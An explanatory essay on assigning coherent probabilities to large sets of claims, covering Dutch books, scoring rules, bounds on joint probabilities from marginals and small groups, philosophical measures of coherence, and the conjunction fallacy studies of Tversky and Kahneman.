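# Assigning Coherent Probabilities to Large Sets of Interacting Claims

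## What does it mean for probabilities over many claims to be coherent?

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is to be true. People usually assign one to a single claim, a statement that is either true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "this patient has pneumonia." But a description of the world, such as a witness statement, a medical history, or a forecast of the next decade, contains many related claims. The probability of the whole description is the probability that every claim in it is true, and calculating it requires knowing how the truth of some claims changes the probabilities of the others.

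Probability theory requires, at a minimum, that the probabilities assigned to a set of claims be coherent, meaning that they could all come from one probability distribution. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief in the 1920s and 1930s. The term "coherent" comes from de Finetti.

### Three claims, eight possibilities

It is Saturday morning, and the claims are that it rained overnight, that the road outside is wet, and that the local football match is off. Each is true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways things could stand. A probability distribution over the three claims gives each of the eight a probability, none of them negative, adding up to 1. These numbers are made up, but not absurd:

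| It rained | Road is wet | Match is off | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.18 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.09 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.01 |
| yes | no | no | 0.02 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.01 |
| no | yes | no | 0.06 |
| no | no | yes | 0.02 |
| no | no | no | 0.61 |

We can calculate every other probability from this table by adding, multiplying and dividing. The marginal probability of a claim is its probability taken alone, which is the sum of the rows where it is true. For rain, that is 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.30. The marginal probability is 0.34 for the wet road and 0.22 for the match being off. A joint probability is the probability that several claims are all true. Rain and a wet road are both true in the top two rows, so their joint probability is 0.27. The joint probability of all three claims is 0.18.

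Those figures fall as the bundle grows (0.30, 0.27, 0.18) because adding a claim can remove rows from the sum but never add any. This gives the conjunction rule, which says that a conjunction is never more probable than any of the claims in it. People often break this rule, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim given that another is true. To find how likely a wet road is given rain, keep only the four rows with rain and ask what share of their total also has a wet road:

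P(wet | rain) = 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9

Two claims are independent when learning that one is true does not change the probability of the other. Their joint probability equals the product of their marginals if and only if they are independent. Rain and the wet road are far from independent, since 0.30 × 0.34 is about 0.10 and their joint probability in the table is 0.27. Multiplying all three marginals gives 0.022, about an eighth of the correct joint probability of 0.18.

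The multiplication that does work uses conditional probabilities. This is the chain rule:

P(rain, wet, off) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(off | rain, wet) = 0.30 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.18

The claims can come in any order, but each factor must be conditional on all the claims before it. For twenty claims, the last factor is the probability of one claim given that the other nineteen are true.

Two more rules complete the kit. The law of total probability recovers a marginal by splitting it into cases:

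P(wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) + P(wet | no rain) × P(no rain) = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34

Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. Someone who looks out and sees a wet road wants the probability of rain given the wet road, and gets it from the reverse:

P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The 0.30 that this person gave to rain before looking is the prior, and the 0.79 afterwards is the posterior.

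### Numbers with no table behind them

In practice, a forecaster states a few probabilities rather than all eight numbers in the table, and these are coherent if at least one table is consistent with all of them. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the same definition in general terms. A list of probabilities for some events is coherent if a single probability measure reproduces every number on the list. In the paper's weather examples, some conditions arise because certain probabilities fix others. For instance, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". Other conditions arise only because every probability must lie between 0 and 1. For instance, P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) cannot exceed 1, because it equals the probability of "warm or rainy".

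A forecaster can easily break a condition of this last kind without noticing. Suppose that on another morning the forecaster gives 0.7 to rain, 0.8 to a wet road, and 0.2 to both. None of these numbers looks odd alone, and the conjunction is less probable than either part, as it should be. But if both have 0.2, then rain with a dry road must have 0.5 and a wet road without rain must have 0.6, which brings the total to 1.3. The remaining possibility, no rain and a dry road, would need a probability of −0.3, so no table of probabilities can match all three numbers.

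The standard way to show that these probabilities are incoherent is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that the forecaster treats each probability as a fair price, and so will buy or sell, for $0.70, a ticket that pays $1 if it rained. A bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket on rain for $0.70 and a ticket on the wet road for $0.80, and buys from the forecaster a ticket on both for $0.20. The forecaster has paid a net $1.30.

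| What happened | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays | Result after the $1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain, wet road | $2 | $1 | −$0.30 |
| rain, dry road | $1 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| no rain, wet road | $1 | $0 | −$0.30 |
| no rain, dry road | $0 | $0 | −$1.30 |

If someone's betting prices are incoherent, meaning that they break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side (Vineberg, *Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that prices that obey the axioms can't lead to such a guaranteed loss, at least when the number of bets is finite.

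The argument is weak as practical advice, as Vineberg acknowledges. The forecaster can decline to bet. A bookmaker who took the other side of all three tickets would give the forecaster a sure gain, which led the philosopher Alan Hájek to construct a parallel "Czech Book" argument for *violating* the axioms. The loss is better understood as a symptom of inconsistency. The three trades together amount to a single ticket on "rain or a wet road", which can never pay more than $1 but is worth $1.30 at the forecaster's own prices. Ramsey and de Finetti both took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. Christensen draws the same comparison in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), where being more confident of P than of "P or Q" looks like the same type of fault as believing P and disbelieving "P or Q".

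A second argument is about accuracy rather than money. For any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better for accuracy whichever claims turn out to be true. Someone with incoherent probabilities would certainly have been more accurate with that set, and switching to it requires no new information. For a coherent set, no alternative scores better in every case.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set receives a lower penalty however the claims turn out. The theorem holds for every continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really think. The best-known such rule, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counting true as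 1 and false as 0. In the example, the forecaster gives 0.7 to rain, 0.8 to a wet road and 0.2 to both, while a coherent rival gives 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. If it rained, the rival's penalty is 0.74 and the forecaster's is 0.77, whether the road is wet or dry. If the road is wet without rain, the penalties are 0.54 and 0.57, and if there is neither rain nor a wet road, they are 0.94 and 1.17.

The proof is geometric. Each possible outcome can be written as a list of ones and zeros for rain, wet road, and both: (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0). De Finetti showed that a forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of these lists. The weights are the entries of the missing table. Plotted in space, the four outcomes are the corners of a solid, and the coherent forecasts fill it. The point (0.7, 0.8, 0.2) lies outside. Moving it to the nearest point in the solid brings it closer to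 all four corners, so the new forecast is closer to the truth whichever outcome occurs.

This doesn't make the rival forecast right, because coherence requires the forecaster to change at least one probability but doesn't determine which. Anyone who knows how rain affects roads would rather keep the 0.7 and the 0.8 and raise the probability of both to about 0.65, which is also coherent.

Coherence can also be too demanding. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, including those nobody has recognised as such. Vineberg's entry discusses people who have no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth, and for whom 0.5 seems more sensible than certainty. The problem gets worse as the set of claims grows, because finding out that two distantly related claims conflict may take a lot of work.

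### Coherent, calibrated, and a good story

Forecasters are calibrated when their probabilities match how often such claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims they give a probability of 0.7 are true. Forecasters can have either calibration or coherence without the other. A forecaster who puts probability 1 on a single row of the table is coherent, but may be wrong about every claim in it.

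Conversely, a forecaster can be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, and a forecaster gives 0.5 to each of six claims: the three results and their three denials. Exactly three of the six are true however the match ends, so the forecaster is always calibrated. But the forecasts are incoherent, because the three results exclude one another and their probabilities add to 1.5. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) also treats coherence and accuracy as separate qualities of a forecast, though it notes recent evidence that more coherent forecasts tend to be more accurate. Despite this useful correlation, checking coherence doesn't replace checking forecasts against outcomes.

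"Coherent" also has an everyday sense, in which a story is coherent when its parts support one another. Philosophers have tried to measure this kind of coherence. Olsson surveys their attempts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* and distinguishes it from obedience to the probability axioms. In one of Olsson's examples, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the story more coherent. By the conjunction rule, however, the longer story cannot be more probable than the shorter one.

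The Saturday table shows the same pattern. One measure in Olsson's survey, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the joint probability of the claims by the product of their individual probabilities, so independent claims score 1. "The road is wet and the match is off" scores about 2.5. Adding "it rained" raises the score to about 8 but lowers the joint probability from 0.19 to 0.18.

Luc Bovens and Olsson have a good reply to this. We usually get such claims from people's reports, and those reports are evidence. If Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl that Tweety cannot fly and Rick that Tweety is a penguin, the fair comparison is between the long story given all three reports and the short story given only the first two, and the long story can be the more probable. So it can be reasonable to trust an account more when its parts fit together. But this does not hold as a general rule. Bovens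 and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of fit guarantees that the better-fitting set is more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible and other things are equal. And when one author has made up all the claims, there are no separate witnesses, so the plain conjunction rule applies.

### How many numbers it takes

The table for three claims has eight rows. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so seven of them determine the eighth. Each further claim doubles the number of rows, so a table for *n* claims requires 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 31 for five claims, 1,023 for ten, and 1,048,575 for twenty. Filling in the twenty-claim table at one number per second would take about twelve days. A hundred claims, perhaps a few pages of ordinary prose, would need about 10³⁰ numbers.

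The chain rule still requires seven numbers: one for rain, two for the wet road (with rain and without) and four for the match. If the claims were independent, *n* claims would need only *n* numbers, but claims that describe the same world are rarely independent.

Koller and Friedman, in the textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation*, call the full table unmanageable from every point of view. A computer can hardly store it, and estimating it would take absurd amounts of data. An expert can't supply it either, because it has too many entries, and most of them are tiny probabilities of events that no person can usefully contemplate. In the table for twenty claims, the average entry is about one in a million, and each entry is the probability of one exact pattern of twenty truths and falsehoods. According to Koller and Friedman, these difficulties were the main barrier to using probability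 in early expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement.

People judge many claims together in courtrooms and in science, and some proposals for making AI systems safe need a prior over whole texts of background claims. Who or what could assign probabilities to such long descriptions of the world?

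## How much do the probabilities of single claims say about the whole bundle?

Nobody can fill in a table with a million rows, but most people can estimate how likely each claim in a description is, which takes only twenty numbers for twenty claims. These numbers limit the joint probability, but for a long bundle the limits can be so far apart that they barely narrow it down.

### The best and worst cases

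The upper limit is the conjunction rule: a bundle is never more probable than its least probable claim. The lower limit comes from the doubts, where the doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability. A bundle fails if at least one claim is false. The probability of that cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts every possible failure at least once, and counts it several times if several claims are false together. So

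max(0, 1 − sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest marginal

These are the Boole-Fréchet bounds. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) traces the argument about summed doubts to George Boole in 1854 and the lower bound for a conjunction to Maurice Fréchet in 1935.

If ten claims each have a probability of 0.95, their probabilities of being false add up to 0.5, so the probability that all ten are true is at least 0.50. It is at most 0.95, the probability of each claim alone. Both extremes are possible. In a raffle with twenty tickets and one prize, each ticket has a 0.95 probability of losing, and the probability that ten given tickets all lose is exactly 0.50. But if ten statements are copied from a register that is either entirely right, with probability 0.95, or entirely wrong, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95.

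If a thousand claims each have probability 0.99, their probabilities of being false add up to 10, so the lower bound on the probability that all of them are true is 0. A raffle with a thousand tickets and ten prizes reaches this bound. Each ticket loses with probability 0.99, but they can't all lose.

| Bundle | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
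| A thousand claims at 0.99 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

People often assume independence when they don't know how the claims are related. In both rows, this assumption gives a number much nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

Sometimes the bounds are enough to judge a bundle. Ten claims at 0.999 have a joint probability between 0.990 and 0.999, whatever the dependence structure, and a single claim at 0.01 limits the joint probability of any bundle containing it to 0.01. The marginals can therefore justify rejecting a long description, but they rarely justify accepting one. Even small doubts (one minus each claim's probability) soon add up to 1, and the lower bound is then 0. For the three claims about rain, the wet road and the football match, the doubts add up to 2.14. The marginals put the joint probability between 0 and 0.22, and the table gives 0.18.

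### The author who expects a mistake

A non-fiction book makes perhaps a thousand claims, and its author presumably believes every one of them. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) noticed that authors also sometimes admit in the preface that the book contains errors. They have good reason to, because readers have sent them corrections to their earlier books. Such an author believes each claim in the book but also believes that at least one of them is false, and knows that these beliefs can't all be true. Dropping the admission hardly seems more rational. As Makinson observes, we would think a philosopher was rash if he announced that all of his present philosophical views were correct.

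One reply treats belief as high probability, say at least 0.95. An author who gives each of a thousand claims a probability of 0.99, and treats them as independent, gives about 0.99996 to "there is at least one error". All 1,001 statements pass the threshold, and the probabilities are coherent. The conflict appears only when someone turns the probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs.

However, the probabilities of single claims don't by themselves require the author to expect an error. Someone who gives each claim 0.99 could coherently give 0.99 to the whole book, as with the clerk's register. In Makinson's story, that would be unreasonable because of the history of corrections, which is evidence about whole books that the author couldn't have gained by examining claims one at a time.

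Treating belief as high probability conflicts with a rule most people accept, that anyone who believes P and believes Q may also believe "P and Q". If belief requires a probability of at least 0.95, and each claim is independent with probability 0.99, the conjunction of five claims meets the threshold (0.951) but the conjunction of six does not (0.941). A second reply is therefore to give up the rule, which one can do without equating belief with any particular probability. The obvious objection is that we use the rule all the time, whenever we draw a conclusion from several premises.

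The lower bound lets us keep part of the conjunction rule, because the doubt about a conjunction is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts. The same limit applies to any conclusion that follows logically from those parts. Three premises at 0.99 give a conclusion a probability of at least 0.97, which is good enough for most purposes, but a thousand such premises guarantee no minimum above zero. Makinson's *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) similarly partly rehabilitates conjunction as a "lossy" rule. In the lottery paradox, as in the raffle, it seems rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win.

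Makinson originally answered differently, by distinguishing between the claim that each of the author's beliefs is rational and the claim that the whole set is. The story shows only that each belief is rational. Makinson admitted the "perhaps unwelcome" consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. But the author has no idea which beliefs are wrong, and giving up all thousand would throw away about 990 true ones to get rid of ten false ones. Keeping the inconsistent set seems better to me, and by 2012 Makinson was proposing criteria for when doing so is reasonable.

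### Why pairs are not enough

If the probabilities of single claims give too little information about the bundle, the natural next step is to consider pairs. For example, three claims could be about one roll of a fair four-sided die. Claim A is that the result is 1 or 2, and claim B is that it is 1 or 3. Claim C has two versions. The first is that the result is 2 or 3, and the second is that it is 1 or 4.

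| | C is "2 or 3" | C is "1 or 4" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each claim | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of each pair | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Probability of all three | 0 | 1/4 |

With the first version, A and B are both true only on a 1, A and C only on a 2, and B and C only on a 3, so no roll makes all three true. With the second, a 1 is the only roll that makes any pair true, and it makes all three true. In both versions each claim has probability 1/2 and each pair has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so every pair is independent. Someone who checked each pair for dependence would find none, multiply the three single probabilities and get 1/8, but the correct answer is 0 in the first version and 1/4 in the second. Ramachandra and Natarajan note that the textbook writer William Feller credited one of the earliest examples of this kind to Sergei Bernstein. Such examples are a problem for the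 "n-way assumption" in an AI safety proposal called learning the prior, which is the assumption that the probabilities of small groups of claims determine the probability of the whole bundle.

Twenty claims have 20 marginal probabilities and 190 pairwise ones, so a person who knew all of them would have 210 of the 1,048,575 numbers in the full joint distribution. But most of the missing numbers may hardly matter to the joint probability, so it's worth working out how much the pairwise probabilities narrow its range.

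Suppose every pair is independent. For ten claims at 0.95, the highest possible joint probability is then 1 minus the ten doubts plus the 45 products of two doubts:

1 − 10 × 0.05 + 45 × 0.05² = 0.6125

Adding the products back corrects for cases where two claims are both false, which the sum of the doubts counted twice. *Exact expressions for the maximal probability that all k-wise independent bits are 1* (Berend, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact maximum for any number of equally probable claims. The expression above equals this maximum when the doubts are small enough. For the minimum, Ramachandra and Natarajan proved a formula that gives 0.95 × (9 × 0.95 − 8) = 0.5225 here.

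| Bundle in which every pair is independent | Lowest | If fully independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at 0.95 | 0.5225 | 0.5987 | 0.6125 |
| Twenty claims at 0.5 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.045 |
| A thousand claims at 0.99 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.09 |

For the ten claims, knowing the probabilities of pairs narrows the range for the joint probability from a width of 0.45 to 0.09. For the thousand claims, it removes most of the range but still allows a joint probability of 0.09, about 2,000 times what full independence gives. In that case, the book has exactly eleven errors with probability 0.90, ten with probability 0.01, and none with probability 0.09. Nobody could detect this pattern by checking the claims two at a time.

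Pairwise probabilities also make coherence harder to check. Any list of marginals is coherent, because a table that treats the claims as independent will match it, but adding pairwise probabilities can make the list incoherent. For example, a home win, a draw and an away win can't each have probability 0.5 if the probability of any two happening together is 0, though two of them could. Deciding whether any table matches a full list of marginals and pairwise probabilities is NP-complete, as Ramachandra and Natarajan report from work by Itamar Pitowsky. This means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

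### How large must the groups be?

If the probabilities of pairs aren't enough, those of groups of three or ten might be. The inclusion-exclusion formula gives the probability that at least one claim is false. It adds each claim's probability of being false, subtracts the probability that both claims are false for every pair, adds the probability that all three are false for every triple, and so on up to the whole bundle. With *n* claims, there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms. In *Approximate Inclusion-Exclusion* (1990), Linial and Nisan asked how closely one can approximate this probability using only the terms for groups of up to *k* claims.

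Stopping the formula early can give a badly wrong answer. If all thousand claims at 0.99 are either true together or false together, the first step gives 10 for a probability that is actually 0.01, and the second step subtracts 4,995. Linial and Nisan found better weights for the terms by turning the question into one about polynomials. Let *m* be the number of false claims. The probabilities for groups of up to *k* claims let us calculate the average of any polynomial in *m* of degree up to *k*. The probability of at least one error is the average of a function that is 0 when *m* is 0 and 1 when *m* is anything from 1 to *n*. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely a polynomial of degree up to *k* can approximate this function. Chebyshev polynomials come close to the best possible approximation.

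When *k* is well above √*n* (about 32 for a thousand claims), the probabilities of all groups of up to *k* claims determine the probability of at least one error to within a factor close to 1. When *k* is below √*n*, two bundles can have the same probabilities for all these groups, but their probabilities of at least one error can differ by a factor of order *n*/*k*².

The joint probability of a set of claims, meaning the probability that all of them are true, is 1 minus the probability that at least one is false, so an estimate of one gives an estimate of the other with the same absolute error. Linial and Nisan's formulas guarantee that if two bundles of a hundred claims have the same joint probability for every group of up to thirty claims, the joint probabilities of the whole bundles differ by less than 0.01. If the bundles match only on groups of up to ten, the guarantee is a difference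 of less than 0.42. Neither group size is practical, because a hundred claims contain about 19 trillion groups of up to ten and about 5 × 10²⁵ groups of up to thirty.

A small absolute error can also be a large relative one. Joint probabilities of 0.00004 and 0.004 are both within 0.01 of zero, but the second is a hundred times the first. Barvinok (2025) makes this point in *Computing the Probability of Intersection* about using Linial and Nisan's estimates for conjunctions. Relative error matters here because the joint probability of a long bundle is often tiny, and anyone comparing two long descriptions wants to know how many times more probable one is than the other.

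The negative result for groups smaller than √*n* also concerns only the worst case. When the groups are much smaller than √*n*, two large bundles can give every group the same probability even though one bundle is almost certainly true throughout and the other almost certainly contains an error. This doesn't show that the claims in an ordinary book behave this way. Linial and Nisan proved that such pairs exist without constructing one, and they listed describing them as an open problem.

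They also solved the case where the probability of every group is known except that of the whole bundle. The largest possible gap is then 2¹⁻ⁿ. For three claims that is 1/4, so no example with three claims can have a larger gap than the die. For twenty claims it is about two in a million, which is twice the joint probability of twenty independent claims at 1/2. A person who knew 1,048,574 of the 1,048,575 probabilities might still be unable to say whether the joint probability was zero or about two in a million.

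All of this assumes exact group probabilities, but people's estimates are rough. Linial and Nisan considered estimates of the probability that all the claims in a group are false that are accurate only to within some error. Their guarantee requires an error so small that the size of its logarithm grows like √*n* log *n*, and I don't know of anyone who estimates probabilities that precisely. With much larger errors, the chance that every claim in the bundle is true can be almost completely undetermined, even with an estimate for every group.

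Knowing something about how the claims depend on each other helps far more than just enlarging the groups. Suppose that in the bundle of a thousand claims, each with probability 0.99, we know that the claims within any group of up to twenty are independent. A bound from Benjamini and colleagues, restated by Berend and colleagues, then limits the probability that all thousand are true to about 0.00007, less than twice the value under full independence. When we knew only that pairs were independent, the limit was 0.09.

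Barvinok proved a result that allows for some dependence. It assumes that independent random quantities settle which claims are true, that each claim depends on only a few of them, and that each claim shares a quantity with only a few other claims. If every doubt is small enough, the probabilities of groups whose size grows with the logarithm of *n* determine the joint probability to within any chosen *relative* error. If a claim depends on two quantities and no claim shares a quantity with more than five others, every doubt must be below about one in 11 million. Barvinok thinks this condition can probably be improved, but some condition of the kind is necessary. The theorem also requires a known pattern of limited dependence, which a person reading a long description usually doesn't have.

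### Claims that support one another

Shogenji's measure of fit is the joint probability divided by the product of the marginals, so it is the factor that multiplying the marginals leaves out. By the chain rule, it is a product of smaller factors, each showing how much the earlier claims raise the probability of the next. On the football Saturday, rain raises the probability of a wet road from 0.34 to 0.9, a factor of about 2.6. Rain and a wet road together raise the probability that the match is off from 0.22 to 0.67, a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these factors give the ratio of 8.

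The range of possible ratios also shows how much the marginals leave undetermined. The ratio can be anything from 0.84 to 1.59 for ten claims at 0.95 each, and anything from 0 to about 23,000 for a thousand claims at 0.99 each. In the die example, the ratio is 1 for every pair of claims, but either 0 or 2 for all three together.

A high ratio doesn't make a bundle likely to be true. *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (Olsson 2001) explains why, starting from a contrast that Shogenji had drawn. A very cautious person believes only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sleep sometimes, and that someone somewhere is humming a tune. These beliefs are unrelated, but almost certainly all true. Medical science as a whole is highly coherent, yet it almost certainly contains errors.

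Olsson's formal version compares two logical truths, which have a ratio of 1 and a joint probability of 1, with two equivalent claims of probability 1/10 each, which have a ratio of 10 and a joint probability of 1/10. The ratio for a pair can never exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two claims' probabilities. Two claims at 0.95 can therefore have a ratio of at most about 1.05, however closely they are connected, and only claims that were improbable to begin with can have a high ratio.

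In defence, Shogenji argued that we should compare only bundles whose marginals have the same product. Among those, a higher ratio necessarily means a higher joint probability. Olsson objected that this restriction is unfair, because the product of the marginals is part of the measure. It is like testing whether a way of life lowers blood pressure while making everyone eat the same diet, when diet is part of the way of life. I think Shogenji's comparison is the right one for a person who already has the marginals and wants the joint probability, but it doesn't help them much, because calculating the ratio requires the joint probability.

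Olsson's other objection is that we should ask how probable the claims are *given that someone believes them*, which the arithmetic doesn't measure. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann study the similar case of claims from separate sources. Suppose one witness reports that a murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is evidence that they are true only if the witnesses haven't conferred and each observed what they report. If two of them saw only the jacket and guessed the rest, the fit is not evidence. The sources must also be partly reliable, because fit is irrelevant when everything they report is true and is only luck when they answer at random.

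For such sources, Bovens and Hartmann derive a simple formula. Let *a*₀ be the prior probability that no claim in the bundle is false, *a*₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Let *x* be the probability that a source reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it reports the claim if it is true. After every source has reported its claim,

P(all true | all reports) = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ)

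Each claim that is false in a possibility multiplies that possibility's weight by *x*, because sources are less likely to report falsehoods. If three separate sources with *x* = 0.5 report the rain, the wet road and the cancelled match, the joint probability rises from 0.18 to 0.54. If the three claims were independent with the same marginals, it would rise only from 0.02 to 0.08. As common sense expects, the bundle is more probable here because its claims fit together.

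But it doesn't always. Two bundles of three claims might each have a prior probability of 0.10 of being entirely true, with the errors spread evenly over the three claims.

| | First bundle | Second bundle |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exactly one false | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Exactly two false | 0.80 | 0 |
| All three false | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shogenji's ratio | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| All true, after reports with *x* = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
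| All true, after reports with *x* = 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The second bundle fits together much better by Shogenji's ratio, and with fairly unreliable sources it is also slightly more probable. With good sources, the first bundle is more probable, because good sources nearly rule out the cases with two or three errors, and the second bundle is more likely to have just one. The order depends on the sources, so no measure of fit can rank the bundles correctly every time. The preprint *Why Coherence Matters* cites eight works that propose such measures and notes that their results can differ fundamentally.

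Bovens and Hartmann settle for a partial ordering instead. When two bundles have the same size and the same prior joint probability, one counts as at least as coherent as the other only if it ends up at least as probable at every level of reliability. By that standard, neither bundle in the table is more coherent than the other.

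## How do people judge conjunctions, and why do they err?

People judge several claims together all the time without writing out a table of probabilities. The simplest check on these judgments is the conjunction rule, under which two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. People are especially likely to break this rule when the added claim makes a better story.

### The Linda problem

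In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a description of a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked which was more probable, "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

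In another version, people ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, including these two. Of the students with no statistical training, 89% ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". So did 85% of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability.

In other versions, one group's list contained the conjunction and the other group's list contained "bank teller", so nobody saw both statements. Among untrained students, the conjunction had an average rank of 3.3, where 1 is the most probable, and "bank teller" had 4.4. Students who saw both statements in one list gave the same averages, although Tversky and Kahneman had expected them to notice the overlap and apply the rule.

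They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people obey it.

| Version of the Linda problem | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, for an imaginary $10 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |

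Another group read two arguments, one giving the logical reason why "bank teller" is more probable and the other appealing to Linda's resemblance to a feminist. The second argument convinced 65% of them. But almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule when the description was only "a 31-year-old woman", so the error depends on how the added claim relates to the description.

### Why detail convinces

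Tversky and Kahneman attribute these errors to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable a claim is by how well it matches their picture of the person or situation. They asked 88 other students to rank the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group, and 85% ranked "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller" below both. Across all eight statements, the average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98.

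The conjunction rule doesn't apply to resemblance. Adding a feature that Linda probably has makes a description match her better, even though it can't make the description more probable.

People can tell how representative something is from how common it is when the question is about numbers. In one group of Stanford students, 68% thought it was more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh over 135. In another group, 78% thought that more female Stanford students weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125.

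An added cause can have the same effect as an added resemblance. In one problem, a health survey picks a Mr. F. at random, and 58% of students thought "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and is over 55" was more probable than "Mr. F. has had a heart attack." Only 29% made the error when the claim about age was instead about an unrelated Mr. G. The probabilities of the single claims were the same in both versions, so the link between age and heart attacks must have caused the higher error rate.

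In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman studied longer-range forecasts by asking people to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Some people judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause.

| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
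| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means. Students answered the first question, and the other two went to participants at an international forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although relations could also have broken down without one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely the effect is *given* the cause than how likely both are together. The higher conditional probability then raises their estimate for the conjunction. A lawyer who guesses at a motive can make a case more convincing in the same way, even though the addition makes the full account less probable.

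Expertise didn't prevent the error either. In the medical study, 103 internists ranked symptoms by probability for several patients. One patient was a woman with blood clots in the lung, for whom shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average across five such problems, 91% of the internists judged the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

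### Did people misunderstand the question?

Participants may have interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might take the first to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case choosing the second as more likely doesn't violate the rules of probability. A physician might likewise take "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient has no other symptoms.

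Tversky and Kahneman checked this with the physicians. In the instructions, they reminded the physicians that the patient could have more than one of the conditions, and at the end they asked whether the physicians had taken each symptom to be the only one or one among others. Of the 62 physicians asked, 60 said "among others". The researchers also showed 24 other physicians the errors they had made on the same questionnaire. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. The medical results are therefore hard to explain as a misreading.

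The objection is stronger for the Linda problem. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reviews several attempts to block the "not a feminist" reading or ask participants about it, and concludes that between 20% and 50% of them probably adopt it. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's own argument is that people take "probable" to mean something like plausible or credible, as it can in ordinary speech. Listeners usually assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda doesn't help them choose between the two statements, so they look for a meaning that makes the description useful.

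To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to someone who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the students broke the rule, and only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In another experiment, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, so that the description had already served a purpose. Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

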